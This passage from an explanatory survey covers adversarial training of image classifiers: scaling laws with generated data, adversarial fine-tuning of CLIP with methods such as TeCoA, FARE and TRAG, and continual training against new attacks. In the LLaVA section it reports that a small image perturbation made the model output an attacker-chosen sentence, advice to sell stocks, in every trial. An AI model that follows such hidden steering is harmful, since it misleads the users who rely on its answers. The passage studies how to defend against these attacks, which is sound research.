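| 200,000 | 89.48% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 90.58% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 90.89% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.15% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 generated images, and clean accuracy also rises. Going from one million to 50 million adds only about a point. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of generated data, because the network trained without it peaked at epoch 91, while the one with 100,000 generated images peaked at epoch 274 and the others at epoch 365 or later.

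With 20 million generated images, longer training helps again. Final robust accuracy rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 65.63% after 800, 67.10% after 1,600 and 67.30% after 2,400. The largest run trained a WideResNet-70-16 on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs, using eight A100 GPUs, and reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. The previous best network of the same design without outside data reached 88.74% clean and 66.11% robust accuracy after training on 100 million images from an older diffusion model.

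The quality of the generated pictures matters as well as their number. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Wang and colleagues varied the FID by changing the number of noise-removal steps. Training on pictures made in five steps, with an FID of 35.54, gave 57.78% robust accuracy. Using 20 steps lowered the FID to 1.82 and raised robust accuracy to 63.35%. More steps brought no further improvement.

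Generated data also changes the best choice of β. With one million generated images, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. If all mistakes are equally bad, the break-even formula implies that β = 5 leads to fewer mistakes only when attackers alter more than about 57% of the inputs, so many developers would be better off with β = 2.

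The idea seems to carry over to other networks and datasets, though the evidence is less detailed. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that more training examples lowered both clean and robust error for a vision transformer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier with the diffusion model's internal representations, and reports that this improves clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

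### A scaling law for robust accuracy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted several scaling laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of seven quality levels. They used almost every image only once per run. All the runs used TRADES with β = 5 and ten-step PGD at 8/255.

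Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on test pictures:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta'}}+E$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. (The exponent β′ has nothing to do with the TRADES weight.) B and E depend on the FID. For the best pictures in the study, with an FID of 1.65, the published constants give

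$$L\approx\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{7.53}{D^{0.23}}+0.561$$

A second fit converts the loss L to robust accuracy, which is about 1.2575 − 0.7496L. This is accuracy under 40-step PGD, and accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about a percentage point lower.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs). The equivalent constant for a language model is 6. The constant is larger here partly because of the ten attack steps, and also because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the picture. The count excludes the compute used to generate the pictures.

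The two exponents are nearly equal, so the best use of a larger budget is to increase N and D at about the same rate. The table shows the budget the formulas give for each further point of robust accuracy, starting from 10²¹ FLOPs.

| Predicted robust accuracy (PGD) | Training compute | Network weights | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.3% | 1 × 10²¹ | 200 million | 640 million |
| 74.3% | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 300 million | 990 million |
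| 75.3% | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 490 million | 1.6 billion |
| 76.3% | 18 × 10²¹ | 820 million | 2.8 billion |

Raising accuracy by three more points takes 18 times the compute. At the full speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assume for an H100 GPU, the compute in the first row would take one GPU about four weeks, and that in the last row about 16 months. Each point requires a larger proportional increase in compute than the one before it, because accuracy is approaching a ceiling. With L = 0.561, the ceiling is 83.7%. If the generated pictures were perfect (an FID of zero), E would fall to 0.48 and the ceiling would rise to 89.8%.

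The formula predicts fairly well just beyond the range of the data it was fitted to. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16, with 366 million weights, on 500 million pictures, using about six times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The formula predicts 73.7% accuracy under PGD, or about 72.7% under AutoAttack, and the measured AutoAttack accuracy was 73.71%. The training batches also included some real pictures, which may explain why the result was about a point higher than predicted. The network still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026.

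They also found that the earlier record network was too large for its compute budget. With the same compute, a network less than a third of its size trained on over three times as many pictures and reached 71.59% robust accuracy instead of 70.69%. The smaller network also takes less compute to run after training. According to the fit, using a network half the ideal size adds only about 10% to the training compute needed to reach the same loss.

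Predictions for much larger budgets are less reliable. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three different formulas and say that they lead to similar conclusions. For 10²⁵ FLOPs and a slightly higher FID, the predicted losses are 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79% when converted with the same line. The first formula has no constant like E, so it puts no ceiling on accuracy. The runs stopped at about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is too little to show directly where accuracy levels off.

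### Pictures that no longer match their labels

A ceiling below 100% could reflect limits of the networks or of the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions and then the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also classified the attacked versions.

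If people would get the other 7,371 attacked pictures right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the 89.8% ceiling for perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the ceiling exists mostly because attacks destroy or replace the object in the picture. They classed 727 attacked pictures as invalid because fewer than two of the four participants got them right and no participant did so with high confidence. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. For example, one attacked picture of a horse looks like a dog.

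Without the invalid test pictures, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, still well below the estimated 96.46% for people. Those pictures therefore explain only part of the network's failures.

The close match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. People averaged about 64% accuracy on the 2,629 attacked pictures and about 89% on the originals. The roughly 11% they misread without an attack account for about 3 of the 9.5 points they lose over the whole test set. The study had only three human participants, all from the research team. The attacks targeted the network, and an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

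The finding still matters for choosing ε, because 8/255 is sometimes enough to turn a picture of one class into a picture of another. It looked comfortably small next to the distances Yang and colleagues measured between existing pictures of different classes, but an attack can create a picture that isn't in the dataset. The ten-step attack used in training can also change a picture's class, in which case the network learns from a wrong label. A sample of attacked training pictures is worth checking before starting a long run.

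### ImageNet

ImageNet pictures are usually 224 pixels on a side, so each has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR picture. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first multi-step PGD training at this scale. The training ran on 53 machines or processes in parallel, including three spares, with 1,600 pictures in each batch. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) concluded that even networks usually considered deep were too shallow for adversarial training on ImageNet.

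Later work saved compute by weakening the training attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) starts from a standard network already trained on ImageNet, then trains it for 50 to 300 epochs with a two-step attack and heavy data augmentation. Each update needs about three times the compute of ordinary training, so 300 epochs use as much as roughly 900 ordinary ones. Its large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached 77.02% clean and 57.96% robust accuracy at 4/255. A newer attack from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) lowered this network's robust accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the result looks reliable. Compute still limits what researchers try, and *Generalist++* used three attack steps instead of ten in its ImageNet experiments for this reason.

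Long runs on ImageNet need frequent checks. The drop from 37.3% to 14.5% in the first table happened when Rice and colleagues continued training a published network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* used a ten-step attack to choose the final version of its larger networks, because a one-step attack gave several versions almost the same score.

### What to buy first

The evidence on CIFAR-10 supports a fairly clear order of steps, starting with early stopping, which needs only a small validation set and can shorten training. The next step is to add 500,000 to one million good generated images, which raised robust accuracy by about 9 points and clean accuracy by more than 6. Longer training is worthwhile once those images are available, and gained the same network another 3 or 4 points. After that, the network and the dataset should grow together, though a smaller network is preferable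 if the model will be used heavily. At around 10²¹ FLOPs, a better training method or better images will probably help more than further scaling.

This order may not hold for other data. Bartoldson and colleagues leave vision transformers and ImageNet to future work, and their fit covers only one budget and one family of networks. An earlier, smaller study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), also found that larger networks brought disproportionately small gains.

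Newer studies don't settle the question, because they measure other things. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size. A shorter account of the study, *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, reports a fall of only about 3 points for a tenfold increase in data. These results seem to favour larger networks, but the study compared existing models trained in many different ways, and its "attacks" included random changes, geometric masks and ordinary corruption. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) compares its own training compute with that of earlier models at equal AutoAttack accuracy. Its defence relies on noise and filtering, so it needs testing against an adaptive attack before anyone can treat it as a way to gain robustness with less compute.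 *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found a more favourable trend in language-model classifiers, where the compute needed for defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest.

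## Starting from a pretrained model

Developers can avoid the large runs described above by fine-tuning a network that someone else has already pretrained, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Adversarial fine-tuning can make such a network robust with a tiny fraction of the compute used to pretrain it. But it can also erase much of what the network learned in pretraining. Accuracy on the fine-tuning data doesn't measure this loss, so developers have to test the network on tasks that the data didn't cover. The same kind of loss can occur in chat models and in robust models that are fine-tuned against a new attack.

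### What CLIP can lose

CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, can do many tasks, which makes the loss easy to measure. Its image encoder φ turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its text encoder ψ does the same for text. Pretraining on 400 million captioned pictures brought the embeddings of matching pictures and texts close together.

To classify a picture, CLIP embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a tulip" for each possible label, t₁, t₂ and so on. It picks the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the picture's, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

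$$f_k(\phi,x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\,\psi(t_k)\big)$$

This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples for the task. The same network can identify car models, flowers and types of land in satellite pictures.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested a large version of CLIP on 13 datasets, and its average accuracy fell from 73.1% on clean pictures to 0.0% under attack at ε = 2/255. They then fine-tuned the image encoder on ImageNet for two epochs with ten-step PGD, which takes 11 times the ordinary compute per picture. This used as much compute as ordinary training on about 28 million pictures. CLIP's pretraining went through its 400 million pictures 32 times, or 12.8 billion in all, so the fine-tuning added only about 0.2% to the pretraining compute.

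### Two things to train towards

TeCoA, the first method of this kind, comes from Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It is ordinary adversarial training with the texts of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the labels:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_{y_i}(\phi,z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(\phi,z)}}$$

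The attack searches for the altered picture z that matches its correct text worst compared with the other ImageNet texts. Training then improves that match while the text encoder stays fixed. Implementations also divide the cosines by a small constant, the temperature. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of over 31 points in robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues proposed, uses neither labels nor texts. Its target is the embedding that the original encoder, φ_org, gave the clean picture:

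$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Here the attack moves the embedding as far as it can from its original position, and training pulls it back.

An invented example with three-number embeddings shows why this matters for other tasks. Suppose the fine-tuning labels are "cat", with text embedding (1, 0, 0), and "dog", with (0, 1, 0). A cat picture has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6), where the 0.6 reflects that it was taken outdoors, and the text "outdoors" has the embedding (0, 0, 1). If fine-tuning changes the picture's embedding to (0.8, 0, −0.6), its cosines with "cat" and "dog" are still 0.8 and 0, so the TeCoA loss stays the same and doesn't discourage the change. But the cosine with "outdoors" goes from 0.6 to −0.6, and a later task that depends on it will fail. The FARE loss for the same change is 1.2² = 1.44,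 so training would discourage it. ImageNet labels cover far more than two directions, which makes the distortion less extreme.

TeCoA also ignores the length of the embedding, because it compares embeddings by cosine similarity. This makes no difference to zero-shot classification, but some language models take CLIP's embeddings as input and use their actual values.

Schlarmann and colleagues proved that keeping a picture's embedding in place limits how much its cosine with any text can change. The change is at most twice the distance the embedding has moved, divided by its original length. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 1, no cosine changes by more than 0.2. But training only holds the embeddings in place for the pictures it uses, here those in ImageNet.

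### Accuracy on unseen datasets

The next table gives average accuracies on the 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning, with ImageNet for comparison. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the first two attacks of AutoAttack, so running all of AutoAttack might lower it a little.

| Model and training ε | ImageNet, clean | Unseen, clean | Unseen, robust at 2/255 | Unseen, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
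| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA at 2/255 raised clean accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 13 points on the unseen datasets, a loss that a developer who tested only on ImageNet would miss. FARE lost 6 points on the unseen datasets, with almost the same robust accuracy as TeCoA at the budget it trained on. By the break-even formula, FARE at 2/255 makes fewer mistakes on unseen tasks than the original CLIP once attackers alter about 12% of the inputs; for TeCoA, the threshold is about 23%.

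FARE's advantage over TeCoA is in clean accuracy. Its half-point lead in robust accuracy at 4/255 comes from one dataset of tissue samples with two labels, on which every model, including the original, scores about 50% on clean pictures, which is chance level. Without that dataset, FARE has 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%. FARE is also less robust than TeCoA when the attack is larger than the one used in training, as the 20.5% in the table shows.

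Clean accuracy fell much more than average on some datasets. On car models, it fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA and to 70.5% with FARE, both trained at 2/255. On satellite pictures, it fell from 62.6% to about 26% with either method. FARE trains the model to match its original embeddings, but nothing in ImageNet looks much like a satellite picture, so training probably never constrained the embeddings of such pictures.

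The choice also affects systems built on CLIP. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, passes CLIP's embeddings to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped in the new encoders without retraining anything else. LLaVA's average score over four captioning and question-answering datasets fell from 76.2 to 71.1 with FARE and to 61.6 with TeCoA, both trained at 2/255. Under attack at that budget, the scores were 2.3 with the original encoder, 33.2 with FARE and 28.3 with TeCoA. With the original encoder, an attack at 4/255 also made LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks, in all 150 trials. The attack never succeeded against the FARE or TeCoA encoders trained at 4/255.

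Researchers explain the loss in different ways. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute it to TeCoA's fixed set of texts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, describe it as overfitting to the fine-tuning data. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also suggests overfitting, and finds that clean accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, drops by about 50 points with TeCoA and 45 with FARE, both trained at 4/255. FARE doesn't use the class texts, so they can't be the whole explanation, and training on a narrow range of pictures seems to do damage too. *Double Visual Defense* therefore makes the pretraining itself adversarial, and reports clean accuracy about level with ordinary CLIP and robust accuracy in identifying car models some 75 points above FARE's. But adversarial pretraining gives up the compute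 savings that made fine-tuning attractive.

### Successors to TeCoA and FARE

Later methods mostly add a term based on the original model to the training loss. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compares seven of them on a smaller CLIP, with training and testing at 2/255. The published averages include ImageNet, which all the methods used for training, so the averages below cover only the 15 unseen datasets. Training times are for two RTX 3090 graphics cards.

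| Method | What it keeps from the original model | Clean | Robust | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | | 65.9% | 0.4% | |
| TeCoA | Nothing explicit | 48.8% | 26.5% | 4.1 h |
| TGA-ZSR | Which parts of a picture it attends to | 51.4% | 28.7% | 7.4 h |
| PMG-AFT | Its predictions | 53.6% | 32.0% | 6.2 h |
| AGFT | Its predictions, in place of the labels | 56.1% | 33.7% | 4.6 h |
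| QT-AFT | Its embeddings, with detailed captions | 56.1% | 30.2% | 3.3 h |
| FARE | Its embeddings | 57.1% | 29.7% | 3.0 h |
| TRAG | Its embeddings, weighted by direction | 58.8% | 34.7% | 4.1 h |

TRAG is Cui and colleagues' own method. FARE penalises a move of the embedding equally in every direction, while matching predictions penalises only those directions that separate the candidate labels. TRAG aims for something in between. Before training, it alters the input to the text encoder slightly for each of the 1,000 class names and records the directions in which the text's embedding moves. It then adds a penalty to the TeCoA loss:

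$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}+\lambda\,\Delta r^{\top}M_x\,\Delta r$$

Δr is the difference between the attacked picture's embedding and the clean picture's original embedding, with both scaled to length 1. The matrix M_x increases the penalty for changes in the recorded directions, giving the most weight to the class names that fit the picture, and λ sets the penalty's overall strength.

Leaving out ImageNet reduces TRAG's lead in clean accuracy over FARE from 2.5 points to 1.7, and its lead in robust accuracy over AGFT from 1.5 to 1.0. A simpler method may also give much of the gain. When Cui and colleagues replaced M_x with an equal penalty in all directions and kept the label loss, they got 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy over all 16 datasets, against 59.6% and 35.1% for TRAG. FARE, which has no label loss, got 57.1% and 29.3%. So combining labels with the original embeddings looks like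 a good default, and M_x adds less than a point to either accuracy. An independent comparison would be useful, because the same group developed AGFT and TRAG, the two most robust methods here.

As in earlier comparisons, baselines need care because their results can depend on the training settings. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), which introduced QT-AFT, points out that the original TeCoA used two-step PGD, ten epochs and ε = 1/255, and that Schlarmann and colleagues got better results from it with ten-step PGD, two epochs and a different optimiser.

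The perturbation size used in training affects forgetting at least as much as the method does. In Cui and colleagues' tests on the 16 datasets, FARE lost 3.7 points of clean accuracy when trained at 1/255, 8.5 at 2/255, 13.1 at 3/255 and 17.9 at 4/255.

### When the new task isn't learned either

Many developers fine-tune for one task and don't mind if the network gets worse at others. Adversarial fine-tuning can still waste the pretraining, because the network may fail to learn the new task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder to recognise car models, with perturbations of up to 4/255, and got 4.9% clean accuracy.

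In that study, adversarial fine-tuning delayed learning. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from the first epoch. At ε = 4/255, it began to rise at around epoch 10 on a dataset of varied objects, epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft, which left little of the run for learning. The proposed remedy starts training with ε = 0 and raises it steadily to the target later in training. With this schedule, the same encoder reached 86.7% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy on cars. Across six networks and five datasets at ε = 4/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 cases, though robust accuracy fell in nine.

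These results show that robust fine-tuning often doesn't need a pretrained model that is already robust, although several earlier studies had concluded that it does. This is useful because very few public models are robust.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and robustness

The opposite loss occurs when ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy but reduces robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) studied this in a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet pictures. They fine-tuned it with seven methods on five datasets, and attacked it repeatedly during training with 15-step PGD at ε = 1/255 to track its robustness.

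On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, several of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 weight updates. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near update 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues think the network first adapts its pretrained features to the task, then picks up the weak, easily reversed features that Tsipras and colleagues described.

They compared methods by plotting the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy each reached during training and measuring the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

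| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | Only the constants added in each layer | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | Small extra layers in compressed form | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | Factors that rescale internal signals | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | A compact correction to the attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
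| Adapter | Small extra layers | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | Only the final layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit seems the better choice overall, although Li and colleagues recommend it for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter on the three harder datasets and far ahead on the other two. Li and colleagues also suggest that methods that adjust the attention layers, such as LoRA, keep more robustness, but LoRA did worse than both full fine-tuning and linear probing on Caltech-256.

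The network had little robustness to lose, because it had no adversarial training and 1/255 is a very small perturbation budget. Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained networks to future work, so their results don't show how quickly such a network would lose robustness. The results are still a reason to check robustness after any fine-tuning.

### Updating only some of the weights

Methods that train few weights save memory, because the optimiser stores state for fewer weights. They also seem a natural way to limit forgetting, since most of the pretrained weights don't change.

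The most extreme version changes none of the network's weights. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trains only an artificial word in CLIP's text prompt, on the grounds that fine-tuning may distort the pretrained features. This can't damage the image encoder, but an attack can still move an image's embedding as far as before. Mao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training a visual prompt, a pattern added to the input, and found fine-tuning better when the loss used the class texts.

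LoRA is a common middle course. It leaves each large weight matrix fixed and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, argue that this form of correction suits adversarial training badly. Their alternative, SAFT, selects individual weights:

1. Run adversarial training for one epoch and add up the size of each weight's gradient.
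2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest totals, looking only at the large matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers.
3. Train with the usual attack, but update only the selected weights.

The reasoning is that robustness depends mostly on a small share of the weights. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting them to zero after full adversarial training cut robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%.

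The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack. ViT-B and ViT-S are vision transformers, of which ViT-B is the larger. Wang, Ding and Wang published memory and time figures only for ViT-B.

| Network and method | Weights trained | Clean | Robust | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, all weights | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% | 6.55 GiB | 4.9 h |
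| ViT-B, LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% | 6.13 GiB | 7.1 h |
| ViT-B, SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% | 5.58 GiB | 4.8 h |
| ViT-S, all weights | 21.4 million | 83.09% | 40.53% | | |
| ViT-S, LoRA | 1.1 million | 75.57% | 34.97% | | |
| ViT-S, SAFT | 0.8 million | 78.13% | 38.47% | | |

SAFT clearly beats LoRA. On Tiny-ImageNet the difference in robust accuracy was even larger, with SAFT at 14.34% and LoRA at 4.89%, although LoRA's clean accuracy was a point higher. SAFT compares less well with training every weight. On ViT-B, it gains 0.45 points of robust accuracy but loses 2.49 points of clean accuracy, so it makes fewer mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 85% of the inputs. On ViT-S, both its robust and clean accuracy are lower.

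SAFT doesn't save time, since every attack step still needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. LoRA is slower because it adds layers to the network. SAFT uses about 15% less memory here. The saving should grow with the model, and Wang, Ding and Wang calculate that it would reach 4.5 GiB for a transformer with 632 million weights and the Adam optimiser.

It is still unclear whether SAFT limits forgetting. The tests covered new and corrupted versions of the same tasks, and SAFT had lower clean accuracy but higher robust accuracy on them than full training. None of the tests measured an ability that the fine-tuning data left out. Changing only the weights SAFT selects could still do a lot of damage, since zeroing them cut clean accuracy from 85% to 30%.

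### A procedure for fine-tuning

The steps below combine these results. The stopping limit in step 2 comes from the break-even formula, and none of the experiments above tested it as a stopping rule.

1. **Choose the held-out tasks.** Pick five to ten datasets that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover, including the tasks the model will actually serve and at least one with very different pictures. Drop any on which the original model is only guessing. Record the original model's clean and robust accuracy on each, using about 1,000 pictures, and keep its individual predictions.
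2. **Set the largest acceptable loss.** For a share q of attacked inputs, a relative cost c of mistakes under attack and an expected robustness gain of G points, the most clean accuracy worth losing is

$$L_{\max}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,c\,G$$

With q = 20%, c = 1 and G = 43, the limit on lost clean accuracy, L_max, is about 11 points. FARE at 2/255 would pass in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests and TeCoA would not. With q = 10%, the limit is under 5 points and both would fail. During fine-tuning, the text encoder should stay fixed, along with any language model that reads the embeddings. Training covers the whole image encoder if memory allows, and a selected few per cent of its weights if not. The original embeddings remain a target, with the label loss added if the labels resemble the eventual tasks. If another model reads the embeddings, the new ones should match the originals at full length,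 as in FARE. For a single new task, ε starts at 0 and rises gradually. Tests several times per epoch should measure clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out tasks, and the share of the original model's correct predictions that survive. The distance between old and new embeddings is a poor substitute. In Cui and colleagues' tests, FARE moved the embeddings least but kept only 39.7% of the correct predictions under attack, against 46.3% for TRAG. The run should end if average clean accuracy on the held-out tasks is more than L_max below the original in two tests in a row, or if any task that users depend on passes its own limit. Training then returns to the last acceptable version and tries a smaller ε. If accuracy on the fine-tuning task itself is still near chance after several epochs, training restarts with a slower rise in ε. The version that is kept should be tested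 with AutoAttack on the fine-tuning task and the held-out tasks, using pictures not used in earlier tests, and tested again after any later fine-tuning, even a small ordinary update.

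## Updating a robust model for new attack types

When someone publishes a new kind of attack, a robust model may need fine-tuning again. The obvious method is a few more epochs of adversarial training with the new attack, but this can undo the model's resistance to older ones. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) measures this forgetting and tests ways to reduce it. The paper calls the repeated updates continual robust training.

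### Adding one attack at a time

They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. They then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on each of three further attacks: StAdv, which moves a picture's pixels slightly so that shapes bend; an ℓ∞ attack with the usual budget of 8/255; and ReColor, which shifts the picture's colours.

Each row below shows the model after training on one more attack, without any examples of the earlier attacks. Union accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly under every attack in a set, here all four. It measures accuracy against an attacker who can use whichever attack works on each picture.

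| Latest training attack | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| StAdv | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99% | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.74% |
| ReColor | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |

Fine-tuning on StAdv lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.45%. Fine-tuning on ℓ∞ then brought ℓ2 accuracy back, probably because both attacks change pixel values directly, but StAdv accuracy fell from 54.5% to 11.17%. After three updates, union accuracy was 2.49%, barely higher than before the first update. Clean accuracy rose in the last two updates, so a developer who tested only clean images and the newest attack would see no problem.

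*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) reports similar forgetting in a vision transformer trained on three attacks in turn.

### Forgetting or conflict?

A model can also lose robustness to an old attack because the old and new attacks conflict. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 is enough to reverse all the weak features but hardly changes the reliable feature, x₁. An ℓ1 budget limits the total size of all changes. With an ℓ1 budget of 2, an attacker can turn x₁ from +1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak features, which has a mean of 10,000 × 0.03 = 300, by only 2.

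So the features that are robust to one attack fail under the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over these two attacks, which is no better than guessing. The conflict seems less severe on real images. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, training on several attacks together usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training a separate model for each.

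Training on both attacks helps distinguish forgetting from a conflict between robustness to one attack and robustness to the other. When Dai and colleagues included ℓ2 attacks in the StAdv update, ℓ2 accuracy was 57.07%, compared with 45.45% without them, and StAdv accuracy was also higher, at 58.67%. About 12 of the 24 points of lost ℓ2 accuracy were therefore avoidable forgetting. Some of the remaining loss was also avoidable, because a penalty described below raised ℓ2 accuracy to 62.22% with no loss on StAdv.

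### Replaying earlier attacks

Replay means including earlier attacks in each update. The most thorough version runs every known attack on each picture and trains on the result with the highest loss. Each update therefore takes longer as the number of attacks grows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it took 4 hours with two attacks and 8.45 hours with four.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, proposed a method that needs less compute because it uses only one attack per batch. The probability of choosing each attack is proportional to the model's recent error under it. If the errors are 30%, 50% and 70%, the probabilities are 20%, 33% and 47%, so training concentrates on the attacks that the model handles worst.

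Croce and Hein began with an ℓ∞-robust ResNet-18 that had 7.7% union accuracy against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10. Three epochs of fine-tuning raised this to 42.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1 point and accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks by about 4 points. Choosing the worst attack for each image gave the same union accuracy, but took 466 seconds per epoch instead of 160. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes a method that chooses among the three norms at each step of a single attack. In Croce and Hein's comparison, it reached 42.6% at 306 seconds per epoch.

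Croce and Hein did not train on ℓ2 attacks in this fine-tuning, yet accuracy against them rose from 59.8% to 68.1%. They explain this with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. If two changes to a picture both leave it on the correct side, so does any blend of the two. By their formula, the blends of ℓ1 changes up to 12 and ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 include every ℓ2 change up to about 0.61, above the usual budget of 0.5. The argument is only approximate for deep networks, but replay may sometimes be able to leave out an attack that others already cover.

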